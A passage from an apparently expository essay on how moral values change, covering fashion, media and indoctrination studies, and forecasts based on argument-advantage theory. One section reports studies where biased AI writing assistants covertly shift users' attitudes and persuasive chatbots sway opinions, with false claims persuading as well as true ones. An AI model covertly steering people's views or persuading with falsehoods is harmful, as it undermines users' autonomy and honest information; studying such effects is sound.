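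Popular songs took a larger share of downloads in all eight worlds than they did among people who chose alone. Different songs succeeded in different worlds, although each world had the same songs to choose from and the same kind of listener. When the researchers repeated the experiment with the songs listed by popularity instead of scattered across the screen, success became even more unequal and harder to predict. Quality still made some difference, since the best songs rarely did very badly and the worst rarely did very well, but almost any other outcome was possible.

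*Leading the Herd Astray* describes a later experiment in which the researchers reversed the popularity ranking and showed the false counts to new participants. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the very best songs regained their popularity in the long run. Salganik and Watts (2009) also found results similar to the original ones with a quite different set of participants.

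A listener in any one world who saw everyone downloading the same song might well have concluded that it was the best. Widespread agreement is therefore weak evidence of merit when people can see what others choose, but much better evidence when several groups agree without seeing one another's choices.

### Whether morals have fashions

In *What You Can't Say* (2004), the programmer and essayist Paul Graham claims that moral opinions follow fashions too. He says these fashions are as arbitrary as those in clothes and as invisible to most people at the time, but far more dangerous, because people lose their jobs or their lives for violating them.

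Graham thinks fashions in clothes often begin by accident, when people copy someone influential, whereas moral fashions begin when a group deliberately creates a taboo. A group does this when it is strong enough to enforce the taboo but nervous enough to need it. The taboo then spreads the way a fashion in clothes does. Ambitious people who want to stand out adopt it first, and a much larger number follow because they are afraid of standing out.

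He offers examples rather than measurements, and one of them is doubtful. He writes that "the age of consent fluctuates like hemlines," but England's record since 1875 looks more like lasting change than fashion. Parliament raised the age of consent for girls from 12 to 13 that year and to 16 in 1885, and it has stayed there since.

In *Beware Moral Fashion*, Robin Hanson argues that people gain status by joining a change early, because doing so shows that they are perceptive and well connected. They can gain this status even if the change isn't an improvement, as long as it isn't obviously worse. Fashions should therefore thrive where choices are visible to others, made individually, and quick and easy to change.

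Fashions should also thrive where people disagree about how to judge quality. Hanson says people don't like to admit that they are following a fashion, so they need to be able to claim that the new thing is better. People can easily find reasons why striped socks look good, and nobody can easily prove them wrong. Engineers who design screws, however, mostly agree on what a good screw does, so nobody can make a useless design fashionable for long.

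Moral norms meet some of these conditions better than others. People see one another's moral opinions and disagree about how to judge them, and repeating an approved opinion about strangers takes little effort. But norms belong to groups, so one person can't replace them as easily as clothes. Acting on an opinion can also require much more sacrifice than stating it, as it did for people who sheltered fugitives. Kiley and Vaisey found that most adults' answers return to a settled baseline, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that moral opinions are easy to change. If Hanson is right about the conditions, fashion should influence the opinions people display more than it influences actions that require some sacrifice.

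### Noise, wandering and direction

Hanson and Graham disagree about how far fashion can shift morals over time. On Hanson's reading, Graham treats moral fashions as random distortions around a fairly stable set of morals. If so, someone could correct for the fashions of their own time by comparing its opinions with those of many other times and places. Hanson thinks moral fashion is more like a *random walk*, in which each change starts where the last one ended and nothing pulls morals back. He adds that the steps need not average zero, so morals can also tend to move in one direction.

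These descriptions lead to very different expectations. Suppose we could score the strictness of a norm each year, and the random part of each year's score, or of each year's step, had a standard deviation of one point. The table gives the expected change between two dates, with the standard deviation after the ± sign.

| Years between the two dates | Noise around a fixed level | Random walk | Random walk with a push of half a point a year |
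|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 ± 1.4 | 0 ± 1 | +0.5 ± 1 |
| 25 | 0 ± 1.4 | 0 ± 5 | +12.5 ± 5 |
| 100 | 0 ± 1.4 | 0 ± 10 | +50 ± 10 |

Hanson says that clothing fashions can't drift very far, because people will put up with only so much discomfort and expense. Morals have no such obvious limit, since a change in morals can change what people will put up with. Approval of a practice can't exceed 100%, but once nearly everyone approves of it, people can start arguing about a more extreme one. Hanson also makes the separate claim that this drift harms societies.

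A reader commenting on Hanson's essay objected that the change looks less like a random walk than movement in one direction, roughly towards utilitarianism, the view that people should do whatever brings about the most good overall. Much recent moral change has continued in one direction. For example, acceptance of same-sex relations in the United States rose for about thirty years after 1990.

This objection works well against a random walk whose steps average zero, but Hanson has already allowed for a push in one direction. That makes his comparison with fashion much less informative, because the push now explains most of the change and needs its own explanation. It might come from better arguments, growing wealth, or a status contest that keeps rewarding people for going a little further, as Lieberson's account of skirts suggests. If fashion can keep widening skirts for fifty years, then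 thirty years of change in one direction could also be fashion.

The American case only partly fits the pattern of a fashion. Acceptance rose slightly faster after 2002 than in the previous decade, even as the view became common. Names lose ground when they become very common, so this rise doesn't look like a taste for rarity. It could be the stage Graham describes, when people join because they fear standing out. But Graham's first adopters wanted to be different, so on his account they should also be the first to move on. Instead, most of the recent decline has been among Republicans, which looks more like political conflict than early adopters losing interest.

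### Evidence that would settle it

Researchers would first need records of many moral norms over several centuries, perhaps from laws, sermons and court cases. With records much longer than fifty years, they could check whether norms swing back, as skirt lengths did. They could also check whether the difference between norms at two dates keeps growing as the dates get further apart, as it does in a random walk, or levels off, as it does when something keeps norms within limits.

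The records must include norms that never caught on. Denrell and Kovács (2015), in *The Effect of Selection Bias in Studies of Fads and Fashions*, followed 662,868 words that first appeared in the New York Times after 1989, most of which hardly anyone used again. They found that studying only the words that became popular exaggerates how much a recent rise in use leads to a further rise. A historian who compared only famous moral causes, such as temperance and the abolition of slavery, could make the same mistake by leaving out forgotten campaigns that grew for a few years and then collapsed.

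With such a collection, researchers could repeat Berger and Le Mens's test on norms, checking whether those that spread quickly also disappear quickly. They could also count how many norms became more permissive. If 20 unrelated norms each had an even chance of becoming more or less permissive, at least 18 would become more permissive only about once in 5,000 trials. But attitudes to divorce, contraception and sex before marriage tend to change together. If the 20 norms formed four groups that each changed as one, all four would become more permissive by chance one time in 16, so that result would be weak evidence against chance.

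Countries could serve as rough versions of the eight music worlds. If a norm spreads on its merits, societies in similar circumstances should arrive at it separately, whereas copying would leave them with different norms. Jackson and Medvedev found that obedience in children became less popular in Australia and more popular in Pakistan, but the two countries' circumstances differ too much for this to be good evidence of copying. Because of Galton's problem, the most useful cases would be societies that had little contact while their laws or customs were changing.

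None of these patterns can show whether a change brought a lasting gain by the standard people claimed to apply. To find out, researchers have to measure the results against that standard. For example, parents who stop hitting their children often say that hitting does lasting harm, so researchers can check whether children are better off without it.

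## Measuring how far outside influence can move values

Fashions mostly spread without anyone planning them, but broadcasters, governments and campaigners often try to change what people want. How far they succeed is hard to measure, because opinion that moves in the direction they hoped for might have moved that way anyway.

### What a study has to show

To attribute a change to an outside influence, researchers need a comparison group of similar people who weren't exposed to it. They also need to measure people's preferences or behaviour rather than audience size, since many people can watch a programme without changing their minds. And they need to measure again later, because an opinion that changes in an afternoon can revert within a month.

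Suppose television reaches some villages and not others. In the villages with television, the share of women who say two children are enough rises from 40% to 55% within a year. In the other villages it rises from 42% to 50%. The simplest estimate compares the two rises:

effect of television = (55 − 40) − (50 − 42) = 7 points

This assumes that the share would have risen equally in both sets of villages without television. Assigning villages at random makes that likely. Without random assignment, researchers can at least check whether the share was changing at the same rate in both sets before television arrived. If the share three years later is 58% in the television villages and 59% in the others, the effect has shrunk to (58 − 40) − (59 − 42) = 1 point, even though more women than ever in the television villages say two children are enough.

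A well-measured effect on behaviour does not show what changed in people's minds. Several different changes could lead a woman to have fewer children after watching a serial, and the census would record the same number of births for each. She may now think that children from small families do better at school, which is a belief. She may think her neighbours no longer pity women with one child, which is a *perceived norm*, or her idea of what others in her group approve of or expect. She may want fewer children than she used to, which is a preference, or care less about tradition in everything she does, which is a general value.

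### Soap operas and small families

Brazilian women had an average of 5.8 children in 1970 and 2.9 in 1991, although the government had no policy of reducing births. Over the same years, television spread to most homes, and the main network, Globo, broadcast popular soap operas about much smaller families. La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea (2012), in *Soap Operas and Fertility*, examined 115 of these soap operas and found that 72% of leading female characters aged 50 or under had no children and 21% had one.

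Globo's signal reached different areas in different years, partly because governments handed out broadcasting licences as political favours, so the researchers could compare areas that had the signal with areas that did not yet have it. In the 2008 version of the paper, La Ferrara and colleagues estimate that the signal lowered a woman's chance of giving birth in a given year by about 0.6 percentage points, when the average was about 9%. Two extra years of schooling were associated with a similar reduction. The signal had no clear effect on women under 25 and a larger one on women over 35, so it seems to have led women to stop having children sooner rather than to start later. Births did not fall before the signal arrived, and they stayed lower for at least ten years afterwards.

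Even so, most of Brazil's decline had other causes. Gaining the signal lowered an area's average number of births per woman aged 15 to 49 by about 0.03, while that average fell by 0.62 between 1970 and 1991. By a separate estimate, each year of coverage lowered it by 0.01, so ten years of coverage would lower it by 0.1, about a sixth of the total fall.

The stories probably mattered, because parents in areas with the signal more often named their children after characters in that year's serials, and a rival network that relied on imported programmes had no significant effect on births. But the census didn't measure attitudes, so the study shows a lasting change in women's behaviour but not which belief, norm or preference lay behind it. *The Impact of the Expansion of Commercial Television Coverage on Fertility* likewise links wider coverage in Indonesia to a lower birth rate.

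In *The Power of TV*, Jensen and Oster (2009) asked people in rural India about their attitudes over three years, during which cable television reached 21 of the 180 villages surveyed. Where it arrived, women became less likely to say that a husband may beat his wife and less likely to prefer sons, and they had fewer children. Some of these effects were as large as the difference between women whose education differed by about five years.

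Iversen and Palmer-Jones (2019), in *All You Need is Cable TV?*, reproduced most of these results from the same data, but found no effect on uneducated women and a smaller effect on tolerance of violence when they combined the survey questions differently. They also found errors in the school enrolment figures. Women may also have learned from city programmes which answers sound modern, and given those answers to interviewers without changing their minds. The three years of data can't show whether the new attitudes lasted.

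A randomised trial in Burkina Faso found that radio can also make people more traditional. For *The Media or the Message* (2021), Glennerster, Murray and Pouliquen gave radios to 1,500 women, while eight of 16 local stations ran a family planning campaign for two and a half years. In areas without the campaign, women given a radio became 5.2 percentage points less likely to use contraception and held more conservative views about gender. In areas with the campaign, use of modern contraception rose by 5.9 points. Both figures are only just statistically significant, but they point in opposite directions, which suggests that the content of the broadcasts matters more than access to a radio.

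### Growing up under another government

A government can control schools, newspapers and jobs for decades, which no experimenter could do. East Germans lived under communist rule from 1945 to 1990, and Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2007), in *Goodbye Lenin (or Not?)*, compared them with West Germans to test whether political systems shape what people want from government. After reunification, East Germans favoured redistribution and state intervention more than West Germans did, even allowing for differences in how much they stood to gain. The difference was greatest among older people, who had lived under communism longest.

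The gap was also narrowing, and Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln calculated that it would close in one to two generations. *Good Bye Lenin Revisited* (2023) reports that the gap remained 27 years after reunification and that convergence had slowed considerably. If a generation is about 25 years, the one-generation estimate was too short. Easterners born after reunification also differed from their Western peers, which suggests that parents had passed on preferences formed under the East German state.

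The division of Germany was an imperfect experiment because millions of people left the East before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, and those who most disliked state control had the strongest reason to go. Their departure would have made the remaining population more favourable to the state even if nobody had changed their mind. It's also unclear why communism would have had this effect. *The Effects of Communism on Popular Preferences*, a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research, mentions both indoctrination and people getting used to a large public sector.

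Support for redistribution is a policy preference. It may reflect how much people value equality in general, but it may also reflect a belief that luck and connections decide who gets rich. To separate the two, researchers would have to ask East and West Germans how they think people become rich, then compare support for redistribution between Easterners and Westerners who give the same answer.

The Nazi government tried harder than most to shape children's views. Schools taught racial hatred in every subject, and 45 of the 105 pages in the Hitler Youth's training handbook were about race. Voigtländer and Voth (2015), in *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany*, looked for lasting effects in surveys from 1996 and 2006, more than fifty years after the regime fell. They defined committed anti-Semites as respondents who gave one of the two most hostile answers on a seven-point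 scale to each of three questions, such as whether Jews have too much influence in the world.

About 10% of Germans born in the 1930s met this definition, compared with 4% of the whole sample. On a broader measure of hostility, an average of seven questions, they scored 0.35 points higher than other generations, who averaged 3.15. People born in the 1930s stood out from those born just before and just after them, and a steady effect of ageing can't produce such a peak.

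Men born in the 1920s are an exception to this peak. They also grew up under the Nazis, but they were no more likely than others to be committed anti-Semites. Voigtländer and Voth think this is because the most fanatical young men volunteered for military units with very high death rates. Two findings support this explanation. Women born in the 1920s did show the increase, and fewer men of that generation survived in places where anti-Semitic activity had been strongest.

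The increase was largest in districts that had voted for anti-Semitic parties before 1914. Teaching that confirmed what children already heard at home explains this pattern more easily than wartime hardship alone, although bombing, hunger and defeat might also have left children of the 1930s bitter. The results therefore suggest that a regime can make an existing prejudice much more extreme. They are weaker evidence that it can create a new one, and about nine in ten people born in the 1930s did not give the extreme answers.

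The survey questions mostly covered what people believed about Jews or how they felt about having them as neighbours or relatives. A child who already valued loyalty and safety could have kept both values and learned to see Jews as a threat to them. The surveys show that the effects of indoctrination lasted half a century, but not that it changed how much people cared about loyalty or safety in general.

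### Correcting a mistake about the neighbours

Sometimes people act against their own views because they misjudge other people's. For *Misperceived Social Norms* (2020), Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott brought together 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh, in groups of 30 from the same area. In an anonymous survey, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. The researchers paid the men for accurately guessing how many others in the room had agreed, but about three-quarters guessed too low.

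They then told half of the men the true number. At the end, every man chose between a gift card and signing his wife up for a service that matches women with jobs. Of those who had not been told the number, 23% chose the service. The share was 9 percentage points higher among those who had. The whole increase came from men who had guessed too low.

Three to five months later, the researchers telephoned the men. Among wives of men who had heard the number, 16% had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6% in the comparison group, and 6% had interviewed for one, compared with 1%. The study was too small to show whether more wives had found work. Men who had heard the number still believed that more of their neighbours supported women working outside the home.

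This can happen without any change in values. Suppose Omar thinks his wife's job would be worth 10 units to the family, and that he would lose 30 units of standing if all his neighbours disapproved. If he thinks 40% of them disapprove, he expects to lose 30 × 0.40 = 12 units, which is more than the job is worth, so he takes the gift card. Once he learns that only 13% disapprove, he expects to lose 3.9 units, so he signs her up. He cares about his family and his standing as much as before. If he later came to believe again that 40% disapproved, he would go back to taking the gift card, whereas a man who had come to value his wife's independence more would have a new reason to sign her up anyway.

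This is probably what happened in Riyadh, since most of the men already supported women working. We can't be certain, because Bursztyn and colleagues did not ask the men for their own opinions again. Sign-ups also seemed to rise among the 65 men who had opposed women working, but in such a small group this could be chance. If the rise was real, some of these men may have changed their minds, or they may only have cared what the others thought.

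The researchers also checked whether men were claiming more support than they felt. In a national survey of about 1,500 men, 82% agreed when asked directly that women should be allowed to work outside the home, and a list experiment, which hides each person's answer, put the figure at 80%. But people can support allowing women to work without thinking it is good for the family. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers* found the same underestimation among students in Riyadh, but markedly different patterns when it asked about effects on the family.

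The correction also worked when women heard it. A Saudi survey company offered about 300 women a choice between a day of interviewing from home and the same kind of work in a shopping mall for 20% more pay. Only 18% chose the mall, but the share was 15 points higher among women the company had told about the 82%.

### Writing assistants and persuasive chatbots

Software can now suggest opinions to people while they write. In an early experiment, reported in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users’ Views* (2023), Maurice Jakesch and colleagues found that a biased assistant shifted both what people wrote about social media and their stated opinions of it.

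In a larger 2026 study, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues had 2,582 people write about political and social issues, some with an assistant that suggested text favouring one side. In a survey after the task, the attitudes of those who used the assistant had moved towards that side. They didn't notice the shift, and telling them about the bias before or after writing did not reduce it, according to Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* adds that the suggestions had more influence than finished arguments given to people to read, perhaps because people came to believe what they had helped to write. But because attitudes were measured at the end of the task, the study can't show whether the change lasted.

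*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers another explanation, based partly on records of 1,291 writing sessions. Writers judged and expanded on whatever the assistant proposed instead of searching their memories for something to say. So an assistant could change which considerations people thought of without changing how much they cared about any of them.

AI assistants might also distort people's perceptions of social norms. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 British adults could edit paragraphs that AI models had written to express the participants' opinions. They did so only 23% of the time, and most of their edits were minor. People who read such paragraphs to learn what others think are therefore partly reading the AI's wording.

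The best evidence on how long AI persuasion lasts comes from conversations. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked British adults to rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100. Some then exchanged text messages with an AI model or a human persuader, typically for 14 minutes, while a comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The 56 elite debaters among the human persuaders, including four world champions, moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI models moved it by 4.6 points more.

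In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues questioned 2,782 of the participants again, five to ten months after their conversations. Among them, the AI models had originally moved opinion by 12.9 points, of which 1.9 remained. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero.

In a separate experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. A conversation with an AI model raised the average gift by 21 pence, while one with a professional fundraiser raised it by 7 pence. When the researchers offered a new £1 about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

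The AI's advantage over human persuaders seems to have come from the amount of information it supplied. It wrote 294 words per reply to the debaters' 54. When the researchers limited its replies to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and participants mostly couldn't tell them apart. Someone who cares about poor families could therefore have switched sides on a policy because of a false claim about how it affects those families, while caring about them as much as before. The experiments measured gifts to one charity and opinions of particular policies, not general values.

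### Which layers have moved

| What moved | Result | Latest measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived norm | Saudi men still thought more neighbours supported women's work | 3–5 months |
| Conduct | 10 points more Saudi wives applied for outside jobs | 3–5 months |
| Conduct | Brazilian women's yearly chance of a birth fell by 0.6 points | 10 years |
| Attitude to a policy | AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 | 5–10 months |
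| Attitude to a group | Germans born in the 1930s scored 0.35 points higher on hostility to Jews | 51–61 years |
| Preference between policies | East Germans still favoured redistribution more | 27 years |

These studies didn't measure how much people care about security, kindness or independence in general, so their results don't show whether outside influence can change those values.

The effects that lasted for decades followed years of schooling or life under a regime, often beginning in childhood, while most of the effect of a short conversation faded within months. Longer exposure may explain the difference, but the German cases also differ from the conversations in many other ways, including people's ages and the penalties for disagreeing. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest testing whether repeated conversations with an AI sustain the effect or add to it, which would show whether length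 of exposure matters by itself.

Adding Schwartz's questionnaire to such an experiment would show whether general values move as well. Researchers would need about 6,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.05 standard deviations in benevolence at the usual 5% significance level. Measuring everyone's values beforehand would lower that number, but a follow-up with 2,782 people could easily miss a shift of that size. Researchers could also apply the test based on Hume's argument, by correcting any false claims at the end and seeing who went back to their old opinion.

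## Forecasting which values will change

Forecasts made before survey results are known test our understanding of changing values better than explanations written afterwards, which can look convincing because the outcome was already known. Forecasters can assume that a norm won't change, project the effect of younger generations replacing older ones, extend the past trend, or use a theory of why opinions change.

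### No change, trends and generations

The no-change method uses the latest figure as the forecast. If moral norms followed a random walk with steps that averaged zero, no method could beat it, because past changes would not help predict the next one. The method works well for stable norms, such as disapproval of adultery. Gallup's *Trends in U.S. Adults' Acceptance of Moral and Values Behaviors* reports that 7% of Americans thought affairs between married people were morally acceptable in 2001 and 8% did in 2025. The method fails when opinion keeps moving in one direction, as it did on gay and lesbian relations, which 40% accepted in 2001 and 71% in 2022.

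Extending the trend deals with steady movement, but a straight line would eventually pass 100%. Forecasters therefore usually work in log-odds:

log-odds = ln(share / (1 − share))

A rise of 0.5 in log-odds takes support for an opinion from 50% to 62%, but from 90% to only 94%. In *Was There a Culture War?*, Baldassarri and Park found that both American parties had adopted more progressive views on moral issues, with Democrats moving first, while opinions on economics and civil rights had mainly sorted by party. This gives a reason to expect trends on moral issues in particular.

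Forecasts that extend a trend fail when the trend reverses. Acceptance of gambling rose from 63% in 2001 to 71% in 2022, then returned to 63% by 2025. Acceptance of pornography rose from 30% in 2011 to 43% in 2018, then fell to 35%. Gallup's *Moral Issues* reports that acceptance of gambling and birth control has since fallen to record lows.

A cohort projection keeps each generation's views fixed and changes only the mix of generations. It uses the same calculation that split the rise in American acceptance of same-sex relations. It fails when people change their minds. According to NatCen (2023), Park and Rhead expected in 2013 that British views on sex would keep liberalising as younger generations replaced older ones. Britain did become more liberal, but King's College London attributes most of the change to all generations changing their views, so a cohort projection would have underestimated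 it.

### Moral argument theory

Unlike these methods, moral argument theory offers an explanation of why opinion moves faster on some issues than on others. The Swedish researchers Kimmo Eriksson and Pontus Strimling first set it out in 2015. The theory distinguishes "individualising" arguments, which appeal to harm, fairness or liberty, from "binding" arguments, which appeal to loyalty, authority or purity. Nearly everyone finds individualising arguments relevant, but binding arguments matter much more to moral conservatives than to moral liberals. An opinion that people can easily defend with individualising arguments should therefore win converts among both conservatives and liberals.

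An opinion's *argument advantage*, which ranges from −1 to 1, is how much better individualising arguments support it than they support the opposite opinion. To measure it, researchers ask people for their view on an issue, show them a list of general arguments, and ask which could justify their own view and which could justify the opposite view. Suppose 60% of people think harm arguments support allowing some practice and 40% think they support forbidding it. The figures are 80% and 20% for fairness arguments, and 90% and 10% for liberty arguments. The argument advantage of allowing the practice is the average of the three differences, (0.2 + 0.6 + 0.8)/3, or about 0.53.

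People who disagree about an issue largely agree about which arguments belong to each side. In *Different Populations Agree on Which Moral Arguments Underlie Which Opinions*, Vartanova, Eriksson and colleagues (2021) collected such judgements on 98 American survey questions. The scores from liberals and conservatives matched almost as closely as those from two random halves of the same sample would, and so did the scores from old and young people.

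A formal model uses the advantage to calculate how fast opinion changes. Imagine 1,000 liberals in a society where every group is evenly split on an issue. Each year everyone discusses it with one random person, and someone who hears a convincing case for the other side has a one-in-ten chance of switching. Of the 500 liberals who reject the favoured opinion, 250 meet a supporter and 25 switch. The advantage makes the 250 supporters who meet an opponent less likely to switch. With an advantage of 0.57, their chance falls to 4.3%, so about 11 switch and the favoured opinion makes a net gain of 14 people. With an advantage of 0.18, about 20 switch and the net gain is only 4 or 5.

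Conservatives find both kinds of argument equally persuasive, so in the first year as many of them switch one way as the other. After that they meet more supporters than opponents, because liberals have moved, and they begin to follow:

yearly change among conservatives = k × q × (liberal support − conservative support)

Here *q* is the share of liberals in the population and *k* is the chance of switching, one in ten in this example. *A cultural evolution theory for contemporary polarization trends in moral opinions* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2024) uses the same idea to explain why the gap between the two groups may widen and later close.

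### How well the theory fits past polls

In 2019, Strimling and three colleagues compared the theory with 44 years of American polling on 74 issues, according to Stockholm University, and reported that it predicted the direction and speed of change with high accuracy. Strimling argues that opinion on same-sex marriage changed rapidly because the case for it rests on fairness and the case against it on authority and purity. Opinion on euthanasia moves more slowly because there are powerful arguments on both sides.

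A later test by Eriksson, Vartanova and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive ability and ideology join forces in the culture war*, covered 35 policies in the General Social Survey. Argument advantage correlated at 0.79 with the trend in support, accounting for about 62% of the variation in trends between policies. Support for legal abortion whenever the woman wants one, a position with an argument advantage, rose from 35% in 1978 to 52% in 2018. Support for removing books about homosexuality from libraries, which has an argument disadvantage, fell from 40% in 1974 to 14%.

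A weakness of these fits is that the researchers asked people about the arguments only recently. Many Americans in 1974 might have said that harm arguments counted against homosexuality, because they thought it endangered children. Changing opinions may have changed which arguments seem to apply, rather than the reverse. Nobody has directly tested whether argument scores stay the same over decades.

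### Two issues worked through

Strimling and colleagues published scores and rates of change for ten issues in the World Values Survey and its European counterpart. The line that best fits them, counting both sides of each issue, is

change in log-odds per decade = 0.84 × argument advantage

If 30% of people accept a behaviour today, the odds of acceptance are 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. Accepting homosexuality has an advantage of 0.57, for which the line predicts a rise of 0.48 in log-odds over ten years. That multiplies the odds by 1.6 and takes acceptance to 41%. The actual worldwide rise was faster, at 0.66 per decade, which would take acceptance to 45%. Accepting suicide has an advantage of only 0.18, so the line predicts 33% acceptance after ten years, while the actual rate would give 35%. The theory correctly predicts the faster rise for homosexuality, but both issues were in the data used to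 fit the line.

Gallup's question on gay and lesbian relations allows a rough comparison of all four methods. The replacement forecasts below add half a point a year because Kranjac and Wagmiller's figures imply that replacement contributed that much annually from 2002 to 2018.

| Method | Forecast for 2022, made from the 2014 figure | Forecast for 2025, made from the 2022 figure |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 58% | 71% |
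| Replacement only | 62% | 73% |
| Argument advantage | 67% | 74% |
| Trend since 2001 | 68% | 75% |
| *Actual result* | *71%* | *64%* |

The methods rank in the opposite order in the two periods. A forecaster who chose the method that had worked best until 2022 would have chosen the worst one for the next three years. One issue can't show which method is best on average, so a fair comparison needs many issues.

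### Forecasts published in advance

Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson (2022), in *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change*, made such a comparison. They first back-tested their method on 63 opinions, forecasting the 2018 survey results as if from an earlier year. They then registered forecasts for 102 opinions from 2020 to 2030, with no change as the benchmark. The pandemic delayed the 2020 survey, so they adjusted the forecasts to 2021, when 60 of the opinions were surveyed again.

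The table gives the typical error in percentage points, meaning the square root of the average squared error.

| Forecast | No change | Trend | Argument advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 to 2018 (back-test) | 6.7 | 5.3 | 4.5 |
| 2014 to 2018 (back-test) | 4.8 | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| 2016 to 2018 (back-test) | 2.9 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 2018 to 2021 (advance forecast) | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.4 |

The back-tests slightly overstate the theory's accuracy, since they use argument scores that nobody had in 2010. In the advance forecast, the theory beat a prediction of no change by a small but statistically significant margin and tied with extrapolating the trend. It got the direction right for 68% of the 60 opinions, against 60% for the trend. Random guessing would rarely reach 68% on 60 independent opinions. But the opinions fell into 21 themes, and if those within each theme moved together, the result would be more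 like getting 14 out of 21, which guessing would match or beat about one time in eleven.

Strimling and colleagues point out that 2021 was a hard year to forecast. The survey's switch to web interviews cut its response rate from 60% to 17%, and the murder of George Floyd and the attack on the US Capitol probably shifted some opinions suddenly. When they left out 14 opinions connected with those events, the theory's error fell to 4.0 points, compared with 4.3 for the trend, and it predicted the direction of change correctly 76% of the time. But they chose these exclusions after seeing the results, and a forecaster can't know in advance which opinions events will shift, so the error of 5.4 points is a better guide to how accurate a real forecast can be.

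The survey's 2022 and 2024 results have since come out, but there seems to be no published score for either year. A policy brief from the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm, where Strimling works, still relies on the 2021 result. It also warns that the model isn't suitable for opinions about economics or technology.

In the model, support among conservatives can't fall while it is below support among liberals. Yet polls show that Republican support for same-sex marriage has dropped sharply since 2022, while Democratic support has held steady. Republicans aren't the same group as moral conservatives, and Strimling and colleagues could also answer that political events cause temporary shifts while arguments have a steady effect. That answer becomes less plausible the longer the decline lasts. If Republican support is still below its 2022 level in 2030 and the arguments on each side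 haven't changed, the theory will have failed on same-sex marriage, the issue that suited it best.

### Thirty-three issues in 94 societies

Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues (2025), in *Global directions of change in moral norms*, tested the theory outside the United States and Britain. They surveyed 965 people in the United States and Greece to measure the arguments on 33 issues, and the two countries' scores agreed almost perfectly. They then estimated how opinion on each issue had moved in 94 societies since the 1980s.

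The correlation between argument advantage and change was 0.87 across ten issues in 50 societies and 0.54 across 15 other issues in 14 societies. The researchers preregistered both analyses but left out countries with severe limits on the press, where people can't argue freely. With all the available data, the correlation was 0.63, so argument advantage accounted for about 40% of the differences in change between issues. Change was also faster in societies where people relied more on individualising arguments.

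The theory failed most clearly on immigration. Giving legal immigrants the same rights as citizens has an argument advantage of 0.47, among the largest in the study, but support fell at a rate that would take it from 50% to 44% in a decade. Strimling and colleagues suggest that as immigration increased, people worried more about its economic effects, which the theory leaves out. The published scores include other failed predictions. Acceptance of parents beating their children rose slightly in the 35 countries with data, even though there are arguments against it based on harm, fairness and liberty. Keeping money one has found became more acceptable despite having no argument advantage.

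The 33 issues also overlap too much to count as 33 separate tests. About half concern sex, marriage, abortion or gender roles, and homosexuality appears twice, once in each set of surveys. A single worldwide shift in sexual morality, whatever its cause, could produce much of the correlation.

### Lasting concerns or one era

If the theory is right, it supports a version of Hume's view in which people keep the same concerns about harm, fairness and liberty, but their opinions of particular practices change as they apply those concerns. Surveys of moral concerns partly fit this view. In each of the 48 societies for which Strimling and colleagues had such data, people relied more on individualising arguments than on binding ones.

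But the results also fit a change in the concerns themselves. Opinions backed by strong binding arguments lost ground (a correlation of −0.65) about as reliably as those backed by strong individualising arguments gained it. The two kinds of argument usually favour opposite sides, so the data can't show whether people kept applying a steady concern for fairness or came to care less about purity and authority. The second would be a change in how people rank their values. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* starts from this possibility and predicts that norms will change if people give individualising concerns more priority relative to binding ones.

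The speed of recent change suggests that the process is fairly new. If acceptance of homosexuality stood at 50% today and had always risen at 0.66 per decade, it would have been about 0.1% a century ago and two in a million a century before that. Acceptance must once have risen much more slowly, or sometimes fallen. Pollock found that parents' discipline became harsher in the early nineteenth century, which we wouldn't expect if harm arguments exerted a steady pressure. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that rising prosperity after industrialisation may have started the process.

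Historians could help settle this by scoring the arguments in old sermons and parliamentary debates, then checking whether the side with the advantage gained support over the next fifty years. The claim that lasting concerns drive the change would be much stronger if this happened in poor and religious societies as well as rich and secular ones. If it happened only after about 1950, the theory would apply only to that period.

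### How well social scientists forecast

Most experts forecast without a formal theory of this kind. *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023) describes two tournaments that tested their accuracy. Teams received monthly American data going back to January 2017 on 12 measures, including life satisfaction, support for each party, political polarisation, and racial and gender bias. In May 2020, 86 teams forecast these measures for the next 12 months, and in November 120 teams forecast them for the following six.

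On average, the scientists' forecasts were no more accurate than three simple statistical models: the historical average, a random walk and a straight-line trend. The scientists beat all three models on only one of the 12 measures in the first tournament and on five in the second. They also did no better overall than 802 members of the public who saw the same data.

The more accurate teams used simpler models and drew on past data rather than theory or intuition alone. They were also more likely to combine several disciplines, to have published research on the subject and to have entered forecasting tournaments before. These differences were small. Model simplicity and tournament experience each explained only about 1% of the variation in accuracy. Teams' confidence had no relation to their accuracy. Recent information also helped. Teams forecast the winter of 2020–21 more accurately in the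 autumn than they had in May.

Both tournaments took place during a pandemic and covered a year at most, so they provide little evidence about forecasts of values over decades. Beating a no-change forecast may even be harder over short periods than over longer ones, because noise and news outweigh any steady movement. In Strimling and colleagues' back-tests, the theory beat the no-change forecast by 0.4 points after two years and by 2.2 points after eight.

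### Expecting to stay the same

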